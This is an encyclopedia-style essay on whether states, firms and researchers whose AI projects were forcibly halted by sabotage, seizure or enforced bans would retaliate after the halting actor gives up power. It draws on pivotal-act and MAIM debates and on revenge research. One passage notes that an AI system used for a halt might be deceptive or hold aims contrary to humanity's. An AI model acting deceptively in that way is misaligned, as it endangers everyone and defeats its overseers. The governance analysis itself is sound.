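# Retaliation against an actor that forcibly halted rival AI projects

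## The halt, the handover and the parties with a grievance

Retaliation against an actor that forcibly halted rival AI projects is a hypothetical problem in AI governance. Some researchers and strategists have seriously proposed that a state, a company or a coalition should stop everyone else's work on advanced AI, because that work might otherwise end in catastrophe or in one rival's domination. An actor that did this would give governments, firms and scientists reason to resent it, and they might be able to retaliate if it later gave up its power.

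A *forcible halt* stops other parties' AI projects without their consent, by sabotage, seizure, threat or an enforced ban. The *halting actor* carries it out, and the *halted parties* are the states, firms and researchers whose work it stops. A moratorium that every major power agreed to and kept would not be a forcible halt, even if engineers objected. A power that refused to sign and then lost its datacentres to an airstrike would be a halted party.

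### Why anyone proposes it

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human-level ability in every domain, would by default kill everyone, because nobody knows how to make its aims compatible with human survival. He argues that voluntary restraint only delays this, because the chips that train AI systems are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the first actor is able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. It doesn't help, he says, if a careful group builds something weak and harmless, because a less careful group will build something stronger a few months later.

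Hence the *pivotal act*: a single action, usually by the first group with powerful AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects. Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which AI models run. He adds that he does not advocate this, and that he picked it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. But he also insists that no weak version exists, since anything able to stop every other project is too powerful to be safe merely because it is limited. (Usage varies a little. A contributor to the forum thread *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* complained that Yudkowsky had elsewhere stretched "pivotal" to cover ways in which an AI might destroy the world; in most conversations the term means only the protective acts.)

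Gamers, film studios and weather forecasters also use graphics processors, so an act anywhere near the scale of the example would give a grievance to many owners who had never thought of building an AGI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, gives a different reason to expect sabotage. Suppose a state sees a rival closing in on superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state's survival is at risk if the rival loses control of the system, which would endanger everyone, but also if the rival keeps control, because it might gain weapons that cancel out nuclear deterrence. They argue that states will disable the project rather than wait. They call the resulting standoff, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage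 them, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the leading powers are already in this position, because a large datacentre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles and an underground one can take three to five times as long to build.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is among those who doubt that the threat would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, take up an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues: a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would still have to divert money into protecting its project, and that in practice they do not expect any state to keep racing regardless of the consequences against a rival that kept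 escalating. If the objection is even partly right, though, some threats will have to be carried out, and there will be parties whose projects were halted by force.

A pivotal act puts one actor above all the others, at least for a time, but a state that sabotages a rival's project under MAIM remains one power among several and can face reprisals almost immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works by preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, and they compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The logic of preemption does not settle what the struck state does afterwards.

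### The means of halting

The most useful list of means comes from an opponent of the idea. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, counts as forcible any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. He names four:

- cyber sabotage, in which the halting actor hacks into competitors' systems and destroys their data;
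- physical sabotage, for instance with tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware without directly harming people;
- social sabotage, in which automated media campaigns turn the public and the law against competitors until they have to close;
- threats, in which the actor demonstrates one of these powers and then bargains with competitors to shut down "or else".

A halt can also be a seizure or an enforced ban. In a seizure, the actor takes the chips, buildings or trained models and may keep using them. Unlike wiping a disk, this leaves the owner with a visible possession to demand back. In an enforced ban, a coalition forbids the work and backs the ban with force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for the signatories of such an agreement to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The ban is an ordinary treaty among its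 members, so only outsiders are halted parties.

Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that somebody will eventually build an unsafe one if the world lets every project run. He disagrees with advocates of pivotal acts about who should act. He argues that a developer with alarming capabilities can show them to neutral, influential outsiders and help those outsiders regulate, whereas a company that plans to attack its competitors will frighten them into racing harder. He even favours building devices that could destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to build them. A commenter on Critch's essay identifies the crux, which is that people who favour unilateral action mostly do so because they do not believe evidence will move the United Nations, or anyone else with authority, in time. The disagreement also matters for grievances, because a halt with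 broad backing has fewer unwilling victims.

Strategists in Washington have begun to discuss some of these means openly. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the think tank Center for a New American Security, set out options in case China neared AGI first. They range from infiltration and cyberattacks to missiles and bombs, which he called the most dangerous. He suggested that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

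The way covert sabotage works lends some support to that suggestion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation from espionage to hidden interference with training runs, open cyberattack, strikes on datacentres and wider hostilities. On the lower rungs the victim may never learn of the attack, because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. A *grievance* is a belief that one was wronged by an identifiable party and is owed redress or revenge. A laboratory that blames its own engineers for a failed model has no grievance against the foreign intelligence service that sabotaged it, although it may acquire one years later when the records become public.

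### The handover

The *handover* is when the halting actor gives up its power to successors or institutions, or restores the former balance of power between states. Before the handover, an actor strong enough to shut down every rival laboratory can presumably also suppress reprisals, by watching the people it has wronged and destroying whatever they rebuild. Afterwards it may be unable to do this, and its former officials, soldiers and engineers may have to travel through, trade with or live in the countries they once coerced.

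The safety of the people who ran the halt depends largely on who takes over the means of enforcing it. If an international agency takes over both enforcement and a duty to protect them, they remain protected after the handover. If the earlier balance of power among states simply returns, they have only the protection their own government can offer.

Fear of revenge could also prevent the handover, because an actor that expects punishment has a reason to keep its power. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) reports a similar pattern among national leaders. Rulers who had presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile at virtually the same rate as other rulers. Since 1998, when states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet, rulers with such records have been about six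 times less likely to go into exile. Krcmaric sees a dilemma because the threat of prosecution should deter atrocities but also make guilty rulers cling to office. A credible promise to punish the halting actor would presumably deter a halt but also discourage a handover after one.

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that only about 8 per cent of leaders who lost office in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, against 80 per cent of those removed by a coup or other irregular process. He attributes the gap to the victors' wish to make sure the old ruler cannot come back. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful, but giving a despot an easy way out* (2016) puts the overall odds outside the West since 1989 at 6.5 per cent for jail and 2 per cent for a violent end, which suggests that the dramatic cases are not typical. A halting actor that steps down on negotiated terms looks more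 like Goemans's regular leavers, and one pushed out by its own allies looks more like the leaders removed irregularly. The comparison is loose, because his leaders mostly had to fear their own countrymen, while the halting actor would have to fear foreigners.

### Who would hold a grievance, and over what

A halted state loses security, sovereignty and standing. The loss of security is worst while the halting actor keeps advanced AI for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect control of AI chips to become a main source of economic and military strength, so a state without them would fall steadily further behind. If the handover really removes that advantage, the loss of security shrinks, but the state's territory has still been violated and it has still suffered the humiliation of having to submit.

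*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in September 2026 by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times in reply to the Stokes report, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It treated the idea as the extreme end of an American campaign to contain Chinese technology. Angry words about a think-tank report are easy to publish, and they are poor evidence of what Beijing would do after a strike. They do show that China could readily describe a halt as an attack on civilians by a jealous competitor, even if those who carried it out regarded it as a rescue.

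Firms lose capital, markets and property. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development takes hardware worth billions of dollars. A company whose value rests on its next model could lose most of that value even if none of its property were damaged. Unlike states, firms can in principle be fully compensated with money. Their shareholders also have obligations and other investments, which may make them quicker to settle.

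The loss is more personal for researchers, who may lose their life's work, or their liberty if the ban carries prison sentences. Critch observes that people in a threatened laboratory would fear for their safety, because an attack on hardware can go wrong and some attackers would target people deliberately, as the assassins of Iranian nuclear scientists did. Hendrycks and colleagues mention extorted insiders as a means of sabotage. If a foreign intelligence service blackmailed someone into wrecking a colleague's project, compensating shareholders would not address that person's grievance.

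The three groups overlap. A researcher may own shares in the firm, and a government may take up a complaint from the researcher or the firm. The government may also trade that complaint away in a peace settlement without consulting them.

### What they might do about it

*Retaliation* is harm done to the halting actor, its people or its allies because of the halt, by force, law, money or sabotage. *Resumption* is the restarting of the halted programme, openly or in secret, whether or not anyone is punished. A government could rebuild its bombed datacentres underground without retaliating against the state that bombed them. Resumption may be more serious for the world's safety, because it brings back the danger the halt was meant to end, whereas sanctions or expulsions would leave the halt in place. Each can also contribute to the other. For example, a restarted AI programme may supply the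 weapons for a later reprisal.

Legal action can seek redress, retaliate, or do both. A company that sues for the value of its destroyed chips wants redress, which a court or a claims commission can provide. A prosecutor who pursues the officials behind the halt in order to punish them is retaliating by legal means. When a lawsuit serves both purposes, the plaintiff's willingness to settle is probably the best sign of which one matters more.

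People may also go on hating the halting actor, and teach their children to hate it, without ever retaliating. Surveys and speeches easily pick up this kind of resentment, so the hostility they record is not a reliable forecast of revenge. A party that stays quiet has not necessarily forgiven the actor either, since it may be waiting until it can withstand the consequences of acting.

### What expected retaliation depends on

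Whether resentment turns into retaliation depends on four things: the strength of the grievance, the means to act on it, a target within reach, and the cost of acting. Let G stand for the value that a halted party puts on a successful reprisal. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, which rises with the party's means and with the exposure of the target. Let C be the cost of trying, including any counterblow. The party retaliates if

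p × G > C.

Goemans explains attempts to remove a leader in much the same terms, by their benefits, their costs and their probability of success.

The handover can prompt a reprisal from a ministry that is no angrier than before, as some invented figures show. Suppose the ministry values a successful reprisal at 100. While the halting actor still watches the ministry's networks, a reprisal has a one in ten chance of success, and attempting it would do the ministry 30 worth of harm. The expected gain is 10, less than the harm, so the ministry does nothing. After the handover, the chance rises to four in ten and the harm falls to 20. The expected gain is now 40, so the ministry strikes.

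Even a very strong grievance may therefore not lead to retaliation. If the halting actor has dissolved itself and its members have disappeared into private life, p may be close to zero, unless the aggrieved party accepts a substitute target such as the members' home country or allies. A party that wants revenge badly enough will accept heavy losses, but it still needs someone to retaliate against. Time can make retaliation either less or more likely, because anger may cool during the same years in which a halted state recovers its strength.

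All the evidence on these quantities is by analogy, because nobody has yet forcibly halted AI projects on this scale. The nearest cases are counterproliferation strikes, which are attacks meant to stop another state from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. There is also some evidence on how firms and researchers respond, from technology bans and expropriations, on what happens after power is gone, from the fates of former rulers, and on how long people hold grievances. The strikes are a biased sample of retaliation, because governments prefer to bomb countries that cannot hit back hard. None of the governments that carried them out had first acquired, and then given up, the power to stop every rival at once.

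## The forecast of strong and lasting retaliation

The most pessimistic forecast is that halted parties keep striking at the halting actor for years after the handover, even though this does them real harm and gains them little. The first reason to expect this is the size of the loss, since a forcible halt takes security, wealth and the right to decide their own future from many parties at once. People also punish those who wrong them even when doing so hurts them too. And because the halt prevents the catastrophe, the halted parties never see what they gained from it. In the inequality p × G > C, G would be so large that neither a poor chance of success nor heavy harm to themselves would deter them.

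### A loss shared by many

The more parties a halt affects, the more likely it is that at least one will retaliate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt stops the work of twenty governments and large firms, and that each has a one in ten chance of attempting a reprisal in the following decade. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Their decisions would not really be independent, because one state's restraint may calm its allies, and each party may hope that another will do the punishing. A single attempt is also much less than a sustained campaign. But the halting actor could not feel safe merely because most of the halted parties had settled.

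Most of those parties would have been nowhere near building an AGI, but they could still want revenge. In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017), McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi use evolutionary psychology to argue that withholding a benefit is equivalent to inflicting a harm, so people take revenge for both. The benefit can be status. They cite Germany and Japan before the Second World War, where resentment at being denied status helped to drive aggression or win support for it. A country that expected to become an AI power in ten years could resent losing that future much as a leading power would resent losing its datacentres.

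A demand can give offence even if it does no damage. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) describe the XYZ Affair, in which French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats. Nobody was hurt, but the American public was furious and backed a stronger military. An order to close one's laboratories under threat would be a much greater insult.

### Fear before the halt and after it

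In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch warns that a company's plan to halt rivals frightens them into racing harder before anyone carries it out. Staff change jobs, and word spreads that the company would violate other companies' property to reach its goals. Fear makes its competitors more desperate and more willing to take risks, and each also wants some control over the future and a chance to apply its own ideas about how to make AI safe.

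Critch's argument goes only as far as the halt itself, so applying it to the aftermath is an inference. Before a halt, rivals have to guess from rumours whether a company would attack them. Afterwards, they know that the halting actor was willing and able to do so, and they would have to weigh any promise not to do it again against that record. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* lends this some support. In its account, a coercing state must convince its target both that it will punish defiance and that it will leave the target alone if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more credible but the assurance less credible, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. A halting actor would have extraordinary power, and having just used it would make that reputation harder to establish.

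Fear of another halt does not by itself imply retaliation, though. If the halting actor has genuinely handed over the means of halting, people who fear a repeat should worry mainly about whoever now holds those means. Fear is also a better reason to build defences and hidden laboratories than to punish anyone. It gives halted parties a motive to attack the actor's former engineers only if those engineers could halt projects again. Fear alone would probably lead to wariness and a good deal of secret research, so a forecast of revenge must also assume that the halted parties are angry.

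### Whether people will pay to punish

McDermott and colleagues distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, their term for measured, tit-for-tat punishment. Negative reciprocity comes from anger and aims to change the offender's behaviour, and it allows reconciliation once the offender admits the wrong. Revenge comes from hatred and is out of proportion to the injury. The avenger wants the offender to suffer, whether or not that achieves anything else. Their main example is nuclear war. A country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, yet few people doubt that it would try. McDermott and colleagues think people evolved a taste for revenge because it deterred attackers, even though an avenger need not be thinking about deterrence.

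The article synthesizes existing research without adding new data, and its main example, a ruined country firing back, has never happened. People's confidence that it would happen is evidence of what they expect of one another, which is weaker than a record of what they do. Some of the research the article cites is also evidence against a long campaign of retaliation. The prospect of retaliating activates reward centres in the brain, but in several studies most people felt worse after they had retaliated.

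Dafoe and colleagues supply the best experimental evidence. In a preregistered experiment in February 2016, they asked 1,761 Americans, recruited online, to read about a dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. One group read only the background, while another also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Reading about the attack raised the share willing to use force from 40 to 64 per cent, the share willing to run at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths from 27 to 38 per cent.

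An attack might increase people's resolve only because it teaches them that the enemy is more aggressive than they had thought. To rule this out, the researchers told two further groups that a Chinese plane had made several dangerously close passes at an American plane. In one version the planes nearly collided; in the other they collided, apparently by chance, and the American pilot died. The two groups held similar beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities, but 58 per cent of those who read about the collision would use force, against 46 per cent of those who read about the near miss. A last group read that a pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol, and they were no more resolved than people who had read of no incident. A pilot's death therefore increased resolve only when it resulted from a confrontation with a rival. The researchers suspect that honour, reputation and a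 wish for vengeance explain the difference, though they do not claim to have separated these motives.

This is good evidence that coercion can provoke people, but much weaker evidence that they will accept heavy losses for revenge. The share willing to accept any risk of war at all rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, and the share willing to accept more than 3,000 American military deaths only from 5 to 7 per cent. When respondents weighed six reasons for their answers, avoiding a deadly conflict came first and punishing China came last, although both the attack and the collision made punishment matter more to them. An earlier pilot study in China gave similar results, so the effect is probably not limited to Americans.

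The experiment also involved a death. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of past crises that fatalities provoke more than anything else. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, which reports experiments in Britain, Israel and the United States, found strong calls for military strikes only after lethal cyberattacks. A halting actor that wiped its rivals' servers without killing anyone might therefore face far less of this anger. The forecast fits a surprise bombing better. Mobley (2015), in a dissertation on revenge between states, argues with preliminary statistical support that governments are more likely to respond disproportionately when an attack breaks the norms of war or makes them more afraid, and bombing civilian datacentres would do both.

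Dissolving the actor that forced the halt might not end the retaliation either. McDermott and colleagues describe how avengers hold every member of an offending group responsible for what a few did, especially if the group looks united. On that account, citizens who had no part in the halt could become targets. A coalition whose members had quarrelled openly over the halt should attract less of such blame than a single determined state.

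### The catastrophe nobody saw

If a halt works, the disaster never happens, so nobody can show the halted parties the deaths it prevented. They can still count their destroyed chips and cancelled contracts. They will compare their position with the future they had expected, in which their own AI made them rich and secure, and will see the halt only as a loss.

Advocates of pivotal acts more or less concede this. A commenter on Critch's essay observed that nearly everyone who discusses such acts imagines a world in which they fear extinction from AI but most other organisations do not. If those organisations shared the fear, they might stop voluntarily. A forcible halt therefore falls mainly on people who think the danger is imaginary or exaggerated.

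Such people would need another explanation for the attack, and the obvious one is a rival's ambition, which the Global Times already alleges. They would not need much proof to believe this. In 1898, the American public was outraged at Spain over the sinking of the USS *Maine*, even though it was still unclear whether the ship had been attacked or had an accident.

The halting actor's belief in the danger makes this harder to repair. Dafoe and colleagues list several incidents in which a public and costly apology eased tension, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. NATO could say the bombing was a mistake. An actor that thinks it saved everyone's life would find it hard to apologise, and apologising while insisting it had been right would probably make things worse.

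This part of the case rests on reasoning, not experiments, and the catastrophe might not stay wholly invisible. A smaller AI disaster before the halt would help people imagine a larger one. If the halting actor had first shown its evidence to neutral outsiders, as Critch recommends, they would be credible witnesses. Even the halted researchers might accept after further study that the danger was real. But proof of the danger would do more to answer complaints about lost profits than about lost sovereignty, because a government could accept the proof and still object that a rival had no right to decide the matter alone.

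### From anger to state policy

Governments decide whether to retaliate, so the forecast also depends on private anger influencing what they do. In *War and Revenge* (2015), Stein argues that democratic leaders find it easier to raise support for war where more citizens believe in revenge. As a proxy, she used how long each democracy had kept the death penalty, and she found that those that kept it longer were significantly more likely to initiate conflicts. In *An Eye for an Eye* (2006), Liberman used support for the death penalty in a similar way and found evidence that a desire to punish shaped American opinion on the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003.

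These findings make this route to retaliation plausible, but they don't measure how often it operates. Countries that keep the death penalty differ from others in many respects, and a country that starts more conflicts is not necessarily avenging particular wrongs. Stein's result also covers only democracies, and China would be among the actors most likely to be halted. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) fill part of that gap in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*. They used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to study Chinese leaders who denounce foreign provocations, and they argue that such leaders face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that spent years telling its people that the halt was a great crime could find it awkward to let the matter go.

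The usual reply is that governments manage public anger and seldom simply obey it. They can restrain it. When Soviet forces shot down an American plane during the Cuban Missile Crisis and killed its pilot, President Kennedy resisted his commanders' pressure to retaliate and made a deal. Governments can also create anger, as the Swedish king did in 1788 when he staged a Russian attack on the town of Puumala, after which parliament agreed to support his war. In a later book, Stein (2019) herself stresses that leaders choose their rhetoric carefully to draw on their citizens' vengefulness.

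However, governments do not fully control anger. McDermott and colleagues note that President McKinley tried and failed to restrain Congress and the public over Cuba, and that Franklin Roosevelt could not bring a reluctant public into the Second World War until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The reply still weakens the forecast. If leaders can usually choose whether to retaliate, their decision will again depend on the chance of success and what they could lose by trying. But a ruler may still gain at home from a reprisal that does the country no good, and that seems quite likely in a state where the halt has become part of the national story.

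Even leaders who want revenge may hesitate if they expect retaliation. *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (2008) presents a mathematical model of two factions that both want revenge. When each can respond to the other's moves, each fights less hard now because it expects the other to retaliate later. If they must instead commit to their plans in advance, the weaker faction fights harder as the stronger one's military capability grows, which would not happen if neither wanted revenge. Since the restraint in the first version depends on an opponent who can hit back, the model implies that the halting actor's former victims would have less reason to hold back if the handover strips it of that ability.

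A dispute that has begun may also be hard to end. Caltech summarises a 2018 model of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down. In the model, two countries whose leaders both face high audience costs tend to avoid disputes with each other, because each knows that the other cannot retreat. Once a dispute begins, as it would with a forcible halt, the same pressure makes it harder to settle.

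### Telling revenge from deterrence

Unlike milder forecasts, this one predicts reprisals that harm the retaliator, bring it no strategic gain and continue after the threat has gone. Sabotage that helps a halted state restart its programme would not support the forecast, because it brings a strategic gain. Stronger evidence would come from a government that had rebuilt its laboratories, faced no further interference and still turned down generous compensation so that it could keep punishing the people responsible.

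Deterrence makes the test harder to apply, because a state may punish one halting actor to warn the next, and from outside this can look exactly like revenge. Revenge would be the likelier motive if the state killed in secret, since a killing that nobody can trace does not warn others, or if it harmed people who had no hand in the halt, since that does little to discourage those who might plan another. One could look for these signs in Iran's conduct after the sabotage of its nuclear programme. The experiments on provocation cannot show how long such a campaign would last, because they record what people feel just after reading about an attack, and the forecast concerns what they would still do about it years later.

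## The forecasts of limited retaliation and of retaliation that depends on the method

A government that strikes back at an attacker usually hopes to deter the next attack or recover what it lost. According to the forecast of limited retaliation, the handover removes most of both benefits, because an actor that can no longer halt anyone does not need to be deterred, and killing its former engineers would not recover any chips. Halted states would protest, sue and perhaps expel some diplomats, but they would spend most of their money on rebuilding.

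### What revenge would gain

In the inequality p × G > C, the value of a successful reprisal, G, combines deterrence, recovered property and the satisfaction of revenge. The invented ministry valued a reprisal at 100 and, after the handover, had a four in ten chance of success at a cost of 20. It strikes only if G is above 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. Suppose that 60 of its 100 came from deterrence, 25 from recovery and 15 from revenge. A handover that ends all risk of another halt removes the 60, which leaves G at 40. The ministry then does nothing, even though a reprisal has become easier and less costly.

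That result depends on the ministry believing that nobody can halt it again. If an international agency inherits the means of halting, and the ministry still puts a value of 20 on deterrence, G is 60 and the ministry strikes, more likely at the agency than at the halting actor. The halting actor could best remove the motive for revenge by destroying its tools, but then nothing would stop the halted projects from resuming.

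Recovering the chips is a weak motive for retaliation if the halting actor blew them up. It is a stronger motive if the actor seized them, since a halted state could freeze the actor's assets or detain its citizens and offer to exchange them for the chips.

People may also want to strike back for reasons unrelated to future danger. In the main experiment of *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 1,848 people in Britain, Israel and the United States watched realistic television reports of attacks on railways. Anger explained the link between seeing an attack and wanting military strikes, but anxiety and feeling threatened did not. If the same is true of a halt, removing the threat would leave much of the public's demand for revenge in place. But the researchers measured feelings minutes after a news report, and a government deciding years later has had time to weigh the consequences.

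### Self-defence and rescue

A halted party might also resent the halt less than expected if it came to accept that the halt was justified. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one, and a rival that sabotages the attempt is preserving a balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they expect norms to adapt, as they did for mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments would then find it easy to justify sabotage to people at home and abroad.

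A government can usually justify an attack to its own citizens and allies, but retaliation depends on what people in the attacked country believe. Hendrycks and Khoja give no evidence that those people would also adopt the new norm. Rehman and colleagues also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That may be right, but a country whose laboratories were years from superintelligence would still not see their destruction as self-defence.

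The argument applies even less if the halt is a pivotal act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. By the same reasoning, nobody should be reassured by a halting actor that shuts down every rival and keeps its own system running. Such an actor has carried out the bid for dominance that they think other states may rightly sabotage. Their defence applies to a state that disables one dangerous project and gains no lasting advantage from doing so.

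Another reason to expect restraint is that the halt may have saved the halted parties' own lives. Those who accept the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues about losing control of AI have less cause for revenge.

Most halted parties would first have to be persuaded of the danger, and explaining it after the halt may not help much. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes a survey experiment on cyberattacks in which the reason given for an attack affected support for retaliation less than the attack itself did.

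Even parties that believe in the danger could feel wronged by the halt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that governments in a race might knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control because they would consider falling behind worse. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A government that had chosen to run the larger risk might see the halting actor as a rival that had denied it a chance to win. The rescue argument is therefore more persuasive to scientists who already feared the technology than to ministers who had weighed the danger and gone ahead.

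### Kroenig and the fear of reprisals

Defenders of counterproliferation strikes have long argued that governments overestimate reprisals. Kroenig (2012) made this argument in *Time to Attack Iran*, soon after a year as an adviser in the Pentagon. He accepted that Iran would have to respond to an American attack on its nuclear plants, to restore deterrence and save face at home. But he expected it to limit its response to avoid provoking a war that could destroy its armed forces or the regime. He wrote that Iran would probably not close the Strait of Hormuz or fire missiles at southern Europe unless it thought its existence was at stake.

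Much of Kroenig's essay is advice on how to keep the response small. He wrote that Washington should make clear that it wanted to destroy the nuclear programme, not the government, and should name the reprisals that would bring devastating punishment. It should also move unneeded staff out of missile range and then accept "several salvos over the course of a few days". He cited Iraq and Syria, neither of which started a war after Israel bombed its reactor.

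His critics replied the same year. *Not Time to Attack Iran* criticized his confidence that the United States could manage all the risks. *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran*, from Stanford's CISAC, called his view of Iran's leaders self-contradictory, because he feared that a bomb would make them aggressive throughout the Middle East yet expected them to respond cautiously to an air raid. The two expectations are not quite inconsistent, because a bomb would shield Iran from the consequences of aggression and a raid would not. But they assume that the leaders would weigh those consequences calmly while their country was under attack.

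Events have since tested both halves of his prediction. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, much as he had predicted. The war that began on 28 February 2026 was not the limited operation he had recommended. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died on its first day, as Bucy (2026) recalls in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*. President Trump also threatened several times to "annihilate" Iran. Charles Peña of the think tank Defense Priorities argues that these threats gave Iran's rulers a strong incentive to endure the consequences of closing the Strait of Hormuz. Iran moved against the strait on 4 March, according to JNS's *Hormuz wasn’t overlooked; it was a tradeoff*.

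The Strait of Hormuz carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In *The Strait of Hormuz shows us the biggest flaw*, Duffy (2026) called a threat to the strait Iran's most foreseeable move. JNS, which defends the war, agrees that the planners foresaw this move. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about the strait several times, but Trump judged the nuclear danger worse.

Opinion on the result of the Iran war is divided. Kavanagh (2026), in *The Iran War and the Future of American Empire*, considers it worse than the most pessimistic predictions. Kroenig's essay, which Drezner examines, is titled "The U.S. Won the War With Iran".

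The two episodes fit Kroenig's claim that the size of the reprisal depends on how far the attack threatens the regime. They give less support to the broader claim that governments fear reprisals too much, since the reprisal people had feared for decades did come. They also show how easily a limited attack can grow into a threat to the regime, because a government that begins by raiding nuclear sites may go on to attack other targets. An actor that shut down all of a rival's AI work would struggle to persuade the rival's leaders that their survival was not at risk.

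### Cyberattacks and bombs with the same effects

If people react less strongly to some kinds of attack than to others, a halting actor might escape the worst retaliation by choosing the right kind. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market, and describe the results in Good Authority. Each participant read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which Schneider (2018) sets out in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*. The attackers used a cyberattack, a conventional attack or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout. This allowed the researchers to compare methods while keeping the harm the same.

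When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. The 13-point gap between the first two is the best available estimate of how much milder the reaction to a cyberattack might be. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none has. Their other explanations are that it is harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and that deaths from a failed power grid would come days later, without the explosions that frighten people.

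The experiments in Britain, Israel and the United States only partly agree, because in them the gap between reactions to cyberattacks and to physical attacks disappeared once people had died. This could be because one study used written descriptions, while the other used professionally made news clips that presented the attackers as terrorists. A halting actor should therefore not count on a milder reaction to a cyberattack that kills people. The two sets of results agree on bloodless sabotage, which makes the advantage of cyberattacks more believable in that case.

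Governments seem to behave much as these publics do. Schneider reports no sign of escalation in the unclassified data on past cyber operations or in war games. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) explain that a state would seldom answer a cyberattack with conventional force because such attacks rarely do enough damage to warrant it. That reason would not apply if a halting actor's code destroyed another country's entire AI programme. The attacks that states have met with restraint did much less damage, and even in the experiment, four in ten Americans wanted airstrikes after the deadly cyberattack.

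### The forecast that depends on the method

The third forecast is that retaliation depends on the method, so two halts that harm their victims equally could provoke very different amounts of it. The forecast's central distinction comes from Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Under Idea A, humanity at large develops emergency devices for destroying AI hardware. Under Idea B, the teams developing AGI plan them. The devices might disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and the emergency might be an AGI that had leaked onto the internet or a nation recklessly building one.

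The same device could wreck the same datacentre under either idea, but the halted parties would know different things about who had used it. Under Idea A they would have broken a rule that many others had agreed to enforce, whereas under Idea B a competitor would have destroyed their property, perhaps using an AI system that nobody else had checked. Critch points out that such a system might itself be deceptive or have aims contrary to humanity's, so the halted parties could also complain that the developer had risked everyone's lives. The forecast extends his reasoning to events after the handover, where six features of the halt matter.

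Critch first wrote of "legitimate" regulation, but a commenter objected that the word blurred several separate complaints together. He agreed and changed it to a "broader base of consensual actors". The new phrase does not specify whose consent would count. Many governments might approve a halt even if the halted state had never accepted their right to decide. China and the United States can each veto action by the United Nations Security Council, so the council could not authorise a halt against either of them. Past cases of authorised and unauthorised coercion are relevant to how much approval by others helps.

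A halting actor that closes its own laboratories along with everyone else's is harder to accuse of seeking power. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a rule that could apply to anyone, a ban on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They say even a country's allies would have good reason to fear its recursion. If the actor enforced the rule only against its enemies, the halt would look like an ordinary attack on a competitor.

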